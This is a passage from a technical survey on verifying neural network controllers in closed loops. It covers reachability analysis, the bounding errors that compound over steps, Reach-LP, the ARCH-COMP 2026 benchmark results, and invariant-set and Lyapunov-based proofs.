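| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 111 | 12 | 60.4 | 0.5 |
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 984 | 562 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 16,348 | 3,941 | 13.3 | 79.1 |

OVERT's 2021 results are now mainly of historical interest. In a comparison on twelve problems, CLIPPER handled ten, CORA eight, and OVERTVerify and OvertPoly four each, mostly because the last two require ReLU controllers. No tool handled the 12-variable quadrotor or the spacecraft docking problem.

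Breaking a product into simpler functions can give tighter bounds than bounding it as a whole. On the unicycle, with the same number of optimisation steps and no splitting, breaking up the products gave a reachable set with less than a third of the volume, but took seven times as long. CLIPPER uses the faster method, bounding each product as a whole, and relies on splitting to tighten the bounds.

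### Polynomial properties

The property being verified can also be nonlinear. A car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, so a rule about when it may accelerate will contain a squared term. Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, and a linear approximation of the rule can cause false alarms.

Suppose the controller's action must not exceed 1 − v², where v is a speed between 0 and 1, and the network outputs 0.6 for every v between 0.4 and 0.6. The linear lower bound on 1 − v² is 1 − v, which falls to 0.4 at v = 0.6, so the linear check reports a violation. The true limit at that speed is 0.64, so the controller stays within the limit.

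Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), remove such false alarms with a method called Mosaic. It first uses OVERT to approximate the polynomial conditions, then gives the resulting linear problem to an ordinary verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Mosaic takes the whole region of inputs around it where no ReLU switches between active and inactive. On this region, the network is a linear function of its inputs plus a constant. Mosaic substitutes that function into the original polynomial condition and uses an exact solver to check whether the region contains a real violation. If no region does, the property holds.

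This makes the method complete as well as sound. The exact solver is practical here because it needs variables only for the network's inputs, not its neurons. The solver's worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables, so giving it the whole network would usually be infeasible.

Mosaic also avoids repeating work when a property combines many conditions with "and" and "or". It first divides the input space into regions, then collects all the unsafe outputs for each region. In an aircraft collision avoidance problem, this produced about 19,000 queries, whereas simply expanding the property could have produced up to 39 trillion.

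The networks in that problem had 270 ReLUs and chose one of nine pieces of advice for a pilot. Teuber and colleagues examined encounters in which the other aircraft flies level, with a separate network for each previous piece of advice. They proved two of the eight networks safe and found violations in the other six. In one violation, the network reverses an earlier instruction to climb, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. For one of the two safe networks, the linear approximation produced false counterexamples, so the proof needed the exact step. (The conditions came from VerSAILLE, a companion method for proofs without a time limit.)

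Completeness depends on the conditions being polynomial, so it doesn't extend to properties that contain a sine.

### Between the samples

All the proofs so far concern a system that moves in steps, but a real pendulum keeps moving between them. For example, if the 1 kg cart from earlier starts at position 4 with velocity 1, and the controller applies a force of −2 for one second, its position after t seconds is 4 + t − t². The cart is at 4 at the start and end of that second but reaches 4.25 halfway through. If the bad states are the positions from 4.2 to 4.3, a proof that checks only the start and end misses the collision.

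The position at the samples may also be wrong. Many discrete-time models are derived from a differential equation by forward Euler integration, which treats the rate of change as constant during each step. For this cart, it keeps the initial velocity of 1 and predicts position 5 after one second. Short steps make the error much smaller, but a proof about the Euler model doesn't automatically apply to the differential equation. Sidrane and colleagues declined to compare OVERT with continuous-time tools because discrete-time and continuous-time systems differ fundamentally.

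If the sampled positions are exact, we can account for the time between samples by enlarging the bad region by Vh/2, where the speed never exceeds V and a step lasts h seconds. This is enough because every moment is within half a step of some sample, so the system is always within Vh/2 of a sampled position. The cart's speed never exceeds 1, so we enlarge the region by 0.5 in both directions. The region then contains position 4, and the cart no longer passes the safety check.

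Taylor-model methods work with the differential equation directly. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that contains everything the polynomial leaves out. Given an equation x′ = f(x), these methods build the polynomial by Picard iteration, which repeatedly substitutes the current approximation g into

x₀ + ∫₀^τ f(g(s)) ds

Here x₀ is the starting state and τ is the time since the start of the step. Take x′ = −x, with x₀ anywhere between 0.5 and 1 and a step of 0.1. Starting from g = x₀, two substitutions give

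x₀(1 − τ + τ²/2)

To bound the error, the method starts with a trial interval of [−0.0002, 0.0002] and substitutes the polynomial plus this interval into the formula again. The new error is at most 0.1³/6 + 0.1 × 0.0002, or about 0.00019. This is within the trial interval, so by a fixed-point argument the true solution stays within 0.0002 of the polynomial. Otherwise, the method would have tried a larger interval.

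The resulting enclosure covers every starting state and every moment from τ = 0 to τ = 0.1. A chain of such enclosures, one for each short step, is called a flowpipe. If the flowpipe contains no bad states, the system avoids them between samples too.

The controller fits into this scheme because it usually acts only at the samples. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) hold each action constant until the next sample. They use CROWN to bound the action by linear functions of the state, insert those bounds into the Taylor model, and follow the differential equation until the network acts again. Full polynomials can have very many terms when there are many state variables, so their tool keeps only a linear part and a limited set of quadratic terms. This lets a graphics processor handle many sets at once, but it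 makes the remainder interval larger when the dynamics are strongly curved.

### Choosing among finitely many actions

Some policies calculate a score for each of a few actions and take the action with the highest score, instead of outputting a force or an angle. The scores change continuously with the state, but the chosen action can change abruptly.

Suppose a vehicle approaches an obstacle that covers the sideways positions |y| ≤ 0.5. The vehicle starts with y in [−0.2, 0.2], and its policy moves it by either −1 or +1. It ends up in [−1.2, −0.8] or [0.8, 1.2], so both actions avoid the obstacle by at least 0.3. We can write the new position as y + 2δ − 1, where δ is 0 or 1. Relaxing δ to the interval [0, 1] also allows δ = 1/2, which leaves y unchanged, so in the relaxed model the vehicle can stay at y = 0 and hit the obstacle.

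Tighter planes can't fix this. Any convex region that contains the safe positions on the left and right also contains the positions between them.

Splitting the input may not help either. Suppose the policy moves right when y ≥ 0.01 and left otherwise, and the verifier keeps halving the interval. The piece containing 0.01 shrinks, but both actions remain possible on it, so the relaxed vehicle can still stay near the centre. The relaxation error does not shrink with the input box as it would for a ReLU or a product, so even a margin of 0.3 doesn't guarantee that input splitting will finish.

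The verifier can solve this by splitting on the chosen action. In the first case, the vehicle moves right, and the verifier adds the constraint that the score for +1 is at least the score for −1. The new position is y + 1, which lies in [0.8, 1.2]. In the second case, the vehicle moves left, and the verifier reverses the constraint. The new position is y − 1, which lies in [−1.2, −0.8]. Neither interval touches the obstacle, so the vehicle is safe. Both cases include states where the scores are equal, so the proof holds however the policy breaks ties.

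With m actions there are m cases, and each adds m − 1 inequalities requiring the chosen action's score to be at least as large as the others. If the bounds show that an action never has the highest score in the current region, the verifier can discard its case. Teuber and colleagues found that a condition for sorting all the scores would make the solver go through every ordering, of which there are 362,880 for nine pieces of advice, so they replaced it with a condition identifying only the highest score.

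A MILP can represent the same choice with a 0–1 variable for each action. If an action switches part of the dynamics on or off, the model contains a product xβ, where β is 0 or 1. The McCormick inequalities are exact for this product because they force it to equal 0 when β = 0 and x when β = 1.

The main difficulty is that the number of cases multiplies at every step. Two actions give 1,024 possible sequences over 10 steps and about 10¹⁵ over 50. Nine actions give about 3.5 billion over 10 steps. Many of these sequences never occur, because the policy usually chooses the same action over large parts of the state space, but too many can still remain. Splitting on ReLUs multiplies cases in the same way. In Sidrane and colleagues' test on the cart with the rotating weight, NNV was tracking nearly 2 million sets by the eighth step.

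A verifier can limit the growth in the number of sets by merging them. The vehicle returns to [−0.2, 0.2] whether it moves right then left or left then right, so merging these two results loses nothing. If every sequence is possible, merging identical sets leaves N + 1 sets after N steps instead of 2ᴺ. In most systems, the sets overlap without matching exactly, so a merged set contains some states that no run reaches. Merging distant sets adds many more such states. If the verifier merges the vehicle's left and right positions into one interval after the first step, it gets [−1.2, 1.2], which contains the whole obstacle.

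## Repeating the step: how errors grow in a feedback loop

A safety property usually covers many steps, and the obvious way to prove it is to repeat the one-step calculation. Forward reachability starts with a box that contains every starting state. It computes a second box that contains every state reachable from the first in one step, then repeats the calculation with the second box as the starting set. If none of the boxes overlaps the bad states, the system is safe up to the last step computed.

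Repeating the step keeps the method sound, by induction. If the box for step t contains every reachable state at step t, and the bounds hold for every state in that box, then the next box contains every reachable state at step t + 1. But each box also contains some states that no run reaches, and the next step has to start from those as well.

### An error that feeds on itself

The two-neuron controller outputs −x, so with the plant x⁺ = x + u the state is 0 after one step and stays there. If the state starts in [−r, r], interval arithmetic bounds the next state within [−2r, 2r], and the LP bounds it within [−r/2, r/2]. Each step therefore doubles the interval bound and halves the LP bound.

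Now keep the controller and change the plant to

x⁺ = 3x + 3u

The next state is still exactly 0. The relaxed controller can still be wrong by up to r/2 in either direction, but the plant multiplies that error by 3, so the LP's box becomes [−1.5r, 1.5r]. The table shows how far each box extends on either side of 0, starting from [−1, 1].

| Step | True state | Intervals, x + u | LP, x + u | LP, 3x + 3u |
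|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 32 | 0.03 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 20 | 0 | about 1 million | 0.000001 | 3,325 |

The last two columns use the same network and relaxation and differ only in the plant's gain, the factor by which it multiplies a change in the action. With x⁺ = g(x + u), the LP's box scales by g/2 at each step, so it shrinks if g is below 2 and grows if g is above 2. The real system settles in one step for every g. A relaxation gap that looks harmless when we test the network alone can therefore make a proof about the loop fail.

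Small differences in the bounding method compound too. If bound propagation uses a lower slope of 0 or 1 for the ReLUs instead of 1/2, the box for 3x + 3u triples each step. After ten steps it extends to 59,049, compared with 58 for a slope of 1/2.

When the boxes shrink, new errors have little effect. Suppose a disturbance of up to 0.1 pushes the state of the first plant at every step. The LP's box then follows r⁺ = r/2 + 0.1 and settles at 0.2, twice the true value of 0.1. For the second plant, the rule is r⁺ = 1.5r + 0.1, so the box grows without bound.

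### Correlations lost between steps

A second error arises even with no network and no relaxation. Suppose a system rotates the square where both coordinates lie in [−1, 1] by 45 degrees per step. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it extends to √2 in each direction. The next step rotates the whole box, including the corners that lie outside the square, so the new enclosing box extends to 2. After eight steps the real square is back where it started, but the box extends to 16.

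In the rotated square, when one coordinate is at its extreme, the other must be 0. A box can't represent this dependence, so enclosing the set in a box again discards it each time.

Rotation is common in control problems because the state of anything that oscillates rotates in the plane of position and velocity. In the test problem of the cart with a rotating weight, a spring connects the cart to a wall. If we ignore the weight's small effect, the cart's state rotates by one radian per second. The starting box extends 0.05 either side of its centre, and the cart must stay within [−2, 2] for 20 seconds. Drawing a new box every second multiplies the box's size by about 1.38, so after 20 seconds it extends about 32 either side.

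Shorter steps make this worse. With a new box every 0.1 seconds, the box grows by a factor of only about 1.09 per step, but after 200 steps it extends 3.7 million on either side.

When few tools existed for such systems, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues warned in *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2019) that simply combining a tool for differential equations with a tool for networks led to "severe overestimation errors". The effects shown in the two examples above probably cause most of these errors.

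### Reach-LP

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, describe a fast way to compute each step when the plant is linear:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + c + ω

Here ω is a disturbance with known limits. The controller receives measurements y, which are linear in the state apart from sensor noise, and this noise also has known limits. The method, Reach-LP, has three stages.

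It first uses CROWN to enclose the controller between two linear functions, valid for every measurement that the current set of states allows:

Ly + p ≤ π(y) ≤ Uy + q

It then picks a direction a in the state space, such as (1, 0) for the first coordinate, and looks for the largest possible value of a·x⁺. In this value, each component of the action is multiplied by a coefficient from aB. As in backward propagation, Reach-LP substitutes the upper function where the coefficient is positive and the lower one where it is negative. It sets the noise terms to their worst values.

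What remains is a linear function of the current state, m·x + n, and the last stage maximises it over the current set. If that set is a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces, this is an LP. It has one variable per state variable and none for the neurons, so it is tiny. If the set is a box with centre s and half-widths ε₁, ε₂ and so on, there is no need for a solver, because the maximum is

m·s + |m₁|ε₁ + |m₂|ε₂ + … + n

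Minimising works the same way. Doing both for each coordinate gives the next box, and using other directions gives a polytope.

For the plant 3x + 3u, a lower slope of 1/2 gives the controller bounds −x − r/2 ≤ u ≤ −x + r/2. Substituting the upper bound into the plant gives 3x + 3(−x + r/2) = 1.5r, the same bound as the LP that includes every neuron. A method that allows the most extreme actions at every state gives a bound of 6r.

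Real actuators have limits, such as the pendulum's torque range of −2 to 2. Everett and colleagues build these into the network with two extra ReLUs. For the pendulum the clipped torque is

2 − ReLU(4 − ReLU(u + 2))

This is exact for any single measurement, but over a range of measurements the verifier must also relax the two new ReLUs. Their lower lines need slope 0, because otherwise the relaxed torque could exceed the limits.

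### The comparison with Reach-SDP

The leading method at the time was Reach-SDP, which bounds the next states with a semidefinite program. For a given starting set, its bounds are tighter than Reach-LP's but take much longer to compute. Reach-LP uses the time saved to divide the starting set into pieces, which more than makes up for its looser relaxation.

*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021), the first version of the work, reported a tenfold reduction in conservatism (the excess size of the computed sets) in half of Reach-SDP's time. The later journal version reports a fivefold reduction in 1/150 of the time. It also adds the formula for boxes, which gives the same bounds as the LP solver about ten times faster, and applies the method to a system with 270 state variables.

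Both headline figures measure the combined effect of linear bounds and partitioning, so they aren't a direct comparison of the two relaxations. Reach-SDP can use the same partitions, but it must then solve slow semidefinite programs for each piece. The figures are also five years old, and neither method was entered in the 2025 or 2026 competitions described below.

### Partitioning the starting set

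The simplest partition is a uniform grid. The verifier runs each cell forward separately for all N steps, and the union of the results contains every reachable state.

Everett and colleagues also describe a greedy version that simulates a sample of runs and records the extremes they reach at each step. It then repeatedly takes the cell whose computed sets extend furthest beyond those extremes and cuts it in half. A cell whose sets already lie within the extremes needs no further cuts, since shrinking its sets couldn't reduce the overall range. The samples only determine which cells to cut, so they don't affect soundness.

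How much partitioning helps depends on which error dominates. Suppose we cut [−1, 1] into five equal pieces for the plant 3x + 3u. In four of them, both neurons are stable and the next state is exactly 0. The middle piece, [−0.2, 0.2], contains the kink, and its box still grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, so it is wider than [−1, 1] after four steps. Cutting the start into 25 pieces postpones this to the eighth step. To keep the box within [−1, 1], the number of pieces has to grow exponentially with the number of steps, unless a cut falls exactly on 0 or the verifier also cuts the later sets.

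Partitioning works much better against curvature, because the error of a line or plane shrinks with the square of the box's width. Take a made-up system whose true sets shrink by 10% per step while curvature adds an error of half the square of the size:

r⁺ = 0.9r + 0.5r²

If r starts below 0.2, it shrinks, and if it starts above 0.2, it grows. From 0.4 it reaches about 22 after ten steps and over 30,000 after twelve. From 0.1 it falls to 0.05 after ten. Splitting the starting interval into four equal pieces, each with r = 0.1 instead of 0.4, therefore makes r shrink instead of grow. This may be why reachable sets often stay small for a while and then suddenly become huge, and why tools can often prove a property for a smaller starting set than the one they were given.

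### Choosing better faces

Another remedy for lost correlations is to change the shape of the sets by using polytopes with more suitable faces. For the rotating square, it is enough to bound x + y and x − y as well as x and y. These bounds exactly describe both the upright square and the square standing on its corner, so the enclosure never grows.

Reach-LP needs its directions in advance, and a fixed list won't suit every rotation. An adaptive polytope changes its directions as it goes. Suppose a step is x⁺ = Mx for an invertible matrix M, and the current set has a face a·x ≤ b. Since x = M⁻¹x⁺, the next states satisfy

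(aM⁻¹)·x⁺ ≤ b

Using aM⁻¹ as the new direction makes the step exact. A system with a neural controller has no single M, but the verifier can linearise the system around one central run and take the directions from that linearisation. A poor choice of direction makes the set looser, but the set still contains every reachable state as long as the verifier computes a valid bound in each new direction.

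immrax, one of the tools in the annual ARCH-COMP comparison, has an algorithm of this kind. According to Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, it propagates polytopes using CROWN and a linearisation around a central trajectory.

### Unrolling several steps

The verifier can also write several steps as one long calculation, with a copy of the network for each step, and bound the final state in terms of the starting state. This avoids drawing a new set after every step. Eight rotations by 45 degrees make a full turn, so unrolling all eight returns the original square exactly.

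For the plant 3x + 3u, unrolling does not tighten the bound. A single LP over both steps allows a state of 2.25, the same as two separate LPs. The state has only one coordinate, so passing an interval between the steps discards no correlations between coordinates. All of the error comes from the triangle relaxations, and unrolling does not narrow their input ranges at the second step.

Unrolling reduces only one of the two kinds of error, and Akintunde and colleagues found that it makes the problem larger and much slower to solve exactly. A compromise is to unroll a few steps, enclose the result in a simple set, and start again from that set.

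Most current tools get a similar benefit by describing the sets differently. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which write every state variable as a polynomial in a shared list of parameters. Sharing the parameters preserves the correlations from one step to the next. CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN to feedback loops and, like Shen and Chou's tool, combines CROWN with Taylor models.

### Working backwards from the bad states

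Backward reachability starts from a target set and looks for the states that lead to it. For a linear plant without a network, this is forward reachability with the variables swapped. A network can't run in reverse, because its weight matrices are usually not invertible and a ReLU maps every negative input to zero.

A relaxation avoids the inversion. The verifier takes a bounded region of possible earlier states, writes the relaxed constraints for one step, and adds the condition that the next state lies in the target. It then minimises and maximises each coordinate of the earlier state under these constraints, and the results form the sides of a box. Every state in the region that leads to the target satisfies the constraints, so the box contains them all.

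Take the plant 3x + 3u with earlier states in [−1, 1], and let the bad states be those from 1 upwards. For a given x, the triangles allow a next state of at most

1.5(1 − |x|)

This is 1 or more only if x lies in [−1/3, 1/3], so the verifier can discard every other state and build new triangles for the smaller interval. These bound the next state by 0.5, so no state in [−1, 1] leads to the bad set. A forward LP over [−1, 1] gives a bound of 1.5, which cannot rule out the bad set. By using the bad set as a constraint, the verifier shrinks the region and tightens the relaxation without splitting into cases.

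For a goal, the computed set must lie inside the true set of states that reach it. Everett and colleagues compute states that are guaranteed to reach a target, so every action within the bounds on the controller must take each state there. If the goal is [−1, 1], the first set of triangles guarantees success only from states with |x| ≥ 1/3, although every state succeeds. Confusing the two kinds of set would be dangerous, because a set of states guaranteed to crash may leave out states that do crash, and an enclosure of the states that reach a goal may include states that don't.

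Errors also grow going backwards. A system that halves distances with each forward step doubles them with each backward step, so taking several backward steps can be hard when the system settles quickly.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is an older way to compute backward sets. It solves a differential equation over the whole state space, usually on a grid, and can represent sets of almost any shape. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for the pendulum but 10²⁴ for a quadrotor with twelve state variables. Everett and colleagues also say that such traditional methods don't account for a neural network in the loop.

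### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP has had a category for neural network controllers since 2019. Unlike VNN-COMP, it covers whole feedback loops. In 2026, four tools attempted twelve benchmarks on identical hardware, though the organisers say they don't aim to rank the tools. The networks are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers.

The table gives the results of the three tools that analysed the systems as specified, with times in seconds. A dash means the tool's results table has no entry. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes, a simpler form of the sets CORA uses, for the network.

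| Problem | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.6 | proved, 4.1 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.5 |
| Cart with rotating weight, 20 s | 4 | 20 | proved, 9.0 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 65.6 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | proved, 7.1 |
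| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 | proved, 7.2 |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 20 | unknown | proved, 67 | proved, 825 |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | – |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 | proved, 7.6 |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | violated, 6.8 | violated, 6.1 | violated, 1.9 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | unknown |
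| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | – | unknown |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 500 | smaller set only, 227 | unknown | – |

The number of variables doesn't predict the difficulty very well. CORA proved the quadrotor property, with twelve variables, in 33 seconds, but failed on docking, with four. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces and needed almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only when every starting range was 100 times narrower. Six variables have a starting range, so that set has 10⁻¹² of the original volume. (In Akinwande and colleagues' comparison, no tool handled the quadrotor. CORA's developers tuned its parameters for each ARCH-COMP benchmark, which may explain the difference.)

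The cart and pole has by far the most steps, because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds. An error that grows by 2% per step grows by a factor of about 20,000 over 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues also suggest that the frequent control steps make this benchmark hard. CORA proved the property only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves under 3% of the original volume.

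For docking, they blame the safety condition, which limits the spacecraft's speed by a nonlinear function of its distance. That is probably only part of the explanation, because CORA's developers report that the reachable set itself explodes, even though the plant is linear and simulated runs look stable. JuliaReach proved the property after halving both velocity ranges.

The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but one had robust training, which adjusts the weights using whole sets of states instead of single states. This reduced CORA's time from 412 seconds to 2.3 seconds and the number of pieces CROWN-Reach needed from 640 to 25.

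Numerical integration introduces errors, so CORA and JuliaReach don't rely on ordinary simulation to establish a violation. When a simulated run breaks the property, CORA encloses that single run with reachability analysis to confirm the violation.

### Results that depend on the model of the loop

immrax assumes that the controller updates its action continuously, whereas the other three tools hold each action until the next control step. For the single pendulum, immrax found a run that violates the property, and the others proved it. Both answers can be right, because they concern different systems. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe the same disagreement for attitude control. The 2026 results are unclear on that one, since immrax's table lists a violation and the accompanying text reports a proof.

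The tools simplified the twelfth benchmark, an aircraft collision avoidance system, in a different way. As in Teuber and colleagues' study, the networks advise a pilot, who may respond here with any of several accelerations. The property should hold for every choice the pilot could make over ten steps. CORA and CROWN-Reach tested only two fixed rules, in which the pilot always takes the middle acceleration or always takes the one that brings the aircraft closer together. JuliaReach tested only the first rule.

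For the two steepest descents among the four initial climb rates, the tools found violations under both rules tested. At a climb rate of −22.5, the system was safe under the middle rule but unsafe under the worst-case rule. At −19.5, it was safe under both, but this doesn't prove it is safe for every pilot. The acceleration that brings the aircraft closer now could change the later advice, so some mixture of choices might be worse than either rule.

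The set of solved problems barely changed between 2025 and 2026. The main improvement was in speed, with JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14. Progress is clearer over a longer period. In 2019, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues needed 305 seconds to verify a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons over the same starting ranges. The three tools in the table now take 0.5 to 3.2 seconds, though on a more powerful computer.

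## Proofs that hold for all time

Reachability analysis proves safety only up to the last step computed, but a cruise controller has to be safe however long the trip lasts. Checking a single step can prove safety for all time if we choose the right set of states. A set S is invariant if, from every state in S, the next state is also in S. A run that starts in S is then in S after one step, and by the same argument after every later step. If S contains every starting state and no bad state, the system is always safe.

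For the two-neuron controller with the plant x + u, the LP showed that a state in [−1, 1] moves to a state in [−1/2, 1/2]. This lies inside [−1, 1], so [−1, 1] is invariant. Interval arithmetic gives only [−2, 2] for the next state, which is too loose to prove invariance.

Relaxation is sound here because invariance is a claim about every next state. The bound on those states can be quite loose, as long as it fits inside S. Errors don't build up, because each step of the argument starts from S, not from the enclosure computed at the previous step. With the earlier disturbance of up to 0.1 per step, the LP's bound of r/2 + 0.1 proves that [−r, r] is invariant for every r ≥ 0.2.

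The hard part is finding S. The set of states that aren't bad usually isn't invariant. For example, a car one metre behind another and closing at 30 metres per second hasn't crashed yet, but it will. The set of states the system can reach is invariant, but it is usually too complicated to compute. We need an invariant set in between that is simple to describe and leaves some slack for the relaxation.

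### Growing a set until it stops growing

In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) find such a set by forward reachability. They compute one enclosure after another and stop when the newest lies inside the union of the earlier ones. That union is invariant, so if it contains no bad state, the system is safe forever. If an enclosure touches a bad state, the result is inconclusive. The procedure may also never stop.

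Whether it stops depends on the shape of the enclosures. Bacci and colleagues use template polyhedra, which bound the set only in user-chosen directions. In their cruise control problem, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and the policy either accelerates or brakes at 1 m/s². A box bounds the two cars' positions separately, without bounding the distance between them directly, and this leads to a false crash report. An octagon also bounds sums and differences of pairs of variables, including that distance. But it still bounds each car's position, and since the cars keep moving, no enclosure ever falls inside the earlier ones.

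The template that works bounds the distance between the cars, their relative speed, the speed of the car in front and the acceleration of the car behind, but not the cars' positions on the road. The procedure can stop because the enclosure is infinitely long in that direction, so a tighter set is not always better for a proof that must hold for all time.

To compute the next enclosure, the method uses a MILP to find how far the reachable states extend in each template direction. It solves a separate problem for each action the policy could choose, each case of the dynamics and each polyhedron in the current set. The MILP encodes the network exactly. For nonlinear dynamics, the method divides the ranges of the relevant variables into a grid, uses interval arithmetic to bound the result in each cell, and adds 0–1 variables that select the cell.

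The table shows how many policies the method proved safe within 300 seconds each.

| System | State variables | Template | Proved | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 2 | Boxes | 11 of 11 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | 2 | Octagons | 11 of 11 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact measurements | 6 | Custom | 20 of 22 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, measurement error up to 0.05 | 6 | Custom | 5 of 22 | 124 s |
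| Cart and pole, steps of 0.001 s | 4 | Custom | 4 of 6 | 67 s |
| Cart and pole, steps of 0.02 s | 4 | Custom | 3 of 6 | 174 s |

The method can't show that a policy is unsafe, so some of the 17 cruise control policies left unproved with noisy measurements may well be safe. Bacci and colleagues' results therefore don't quite support their statement that only a small fraction of the policies remain safe under noise.

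The cart-and-pole proofs show that the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright, but Bacci and colleagues removed the limit on the cart's position, so the cart may roll arbitrarily far along its track. The equations are a forward Euler model, so the proofs don't directly cover the motion between steps.

For comparison, they analysed each network in isolation to find the range of measurements for which it could choose each action, then used those ranges in the loop. This did not prove any of the policies safe.

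### Lyapunov and barrier functions

We can also describe an invariant set with a function instead of listing its faces. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state, somewhat like an energy. It is 0 at the equilibrium, where the system should settle, and positive everywhere else, and it decreases along every run. The states with V(x) < ρ form a level set. Since V never rises, no run leaves the level set, and if V falls by at least a fixed fraction at every step, every run in the set also converges to the equilibrium. Convergence is a stronger claim than safety, which allows the system to move around inside the set forever.

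A barrier function h proves only that runs stay in a safe set. It is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside. For a continuous-time system, Li and colleagues require that, wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

rate of change of h along the run ≥ −αh(x)

for some α > 0. Deep inside the safe set, h may fall quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero at the edge. A run that starts with h = h₀ therefore has h at least h₀e^(−αt) after t seconds, which is never negative.

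The condition for a control barrier function is weaker, requiring only that in every safe state some permitted action satisfies this inequality. Relaxing the actions would be unsound because the verifier must prove that such an action exists. If the action enters the dynamics linearly and the permitted actions form a polytope, the best action is always at a corner. The verifier can then check the actual corners and relax only the dependence on the state. The resulting proof shows that a safe action is available, but not that the network outputs it.

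### The condition that the verifier checks

α,β-CROWN works on boxes, so the task is to turn a claim about a level set into a claim about a box. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, do this with a condition that Li and colleagues also use. Take a box B around the equilibrium (until now, B stood for the bad states). Write x⁺ for the next state, and choose a fraction κ between 0 and 1. For every x in B, at least one of these must hold:

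- V(x) ≥ ρ
- x⁺ is in B and V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

Let S be the states in B with V(x) < ρ. For any state in S, the first line is false, so the second must be true. The next state is in B with a smaller value of V, so it is also in S. S is therefore invariant, and V shrinks by at least the fraction κ at every step. With κ = 0.1, V falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps.

Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in the box, which can be impossible. In the pendulum from the first section, gravity contributes 15 sin θ and the controller at most 6. When the pendulum is at rest 30 degrees from upright, gravity contributes 7.5, so the pendulum starts to fall whatever the network does. A V that grows with the angle and the speed must rise there. The condition above avoids this problem because ρ can be made small enough to exclude such states. When Yang and colleagues tried the older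 requirement on a planar quadrotor, they could always find counterexamples during training.

Even if V falls throughout the box, a run can still leave through one of the sides, so the box need not be invariant. The earlier methods therefore certified only the largest level set that fits inside the box. Yang and colleagues give the example of two variables that both shrink by 10% per step, with V(x) = x₁² + x₂² and the box [−1, 1]². The older approach certifies the disc of radius 1, which covers 79% of the square. In six dimensions, the corresponding ball would fill only 8% of the box. The new condition certifies the whole square, because it separately checks that the next state stays in the box.

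The verifier checks the condition by branch and bound, discarding a piece of the box as soon as either alternative holds throughout it. It finds the largest ρ it can prove by bisection, repeating the check for each candidate value.

### Why the proof fails at the equilibrium

At the equilibrium, V(x) and V(x⁺) are both 0, so the condition holds with no margin. A relaxation over a box around that point usually has a positive gap, however small the box is.

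The two-neuron controller with V(x) = |x| shows the problem. Over [−p, q], the LP allows a next state of pq/(p + q) when x = 0. This is positive, but the condition requires V(x⁺) ≤ 0 there, so the proof fails on every interval with 0 in its interior. As before, splitting exactly at 0 solves this. Yang and colleagues changed α,β-CROWN's splitting rule to favour splits at the equilibrium.

With curved functions, even that cut may not be enough. Suppose the closed loop halves the state, so x⁺ = x/2, and take V(x) = x² and κ = 0.1. The condition is x²/4 ≤ 0.9x², which is true for every x. But a verifier that relaxes the two squares separately has to replace the left-hand side with an upper bound. Over [0, w] the best linear upper bound is the secant wx/4, which is larger than 0.9x² for x between 0 and about 0.28w. Shrinking w doesn't help, since both sides shrink in the same proportion.

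The same relaxation works away from 0. On [w, 2w], a secant for the left-hand side and a tangent for the right prove the condition immediately for any w > 0. The verifier can prove it on [1/2, 1], then [1/4, 1/2], then [1/8, 1/4], but an interval touching 0 always remains.

One remedy is to allow a small tolerance. An example in Li and colleagues' tutorial uses κ = 0.1 and allows V(x⁺) to exceed 0.9V(x) by up to 10⁻⁶. V still falls towards 10⁻⁵, the level at which a 10% reduction equals the tolerance, but the proof doesn't show that it goes any lower. If V(x) = x², the state ends up within about 0.003 of the equilibrium. By the same arithmetic, if a real disturbance adds at most ν to V per step, the level set stays invariant as long as ν ≤ κρ.

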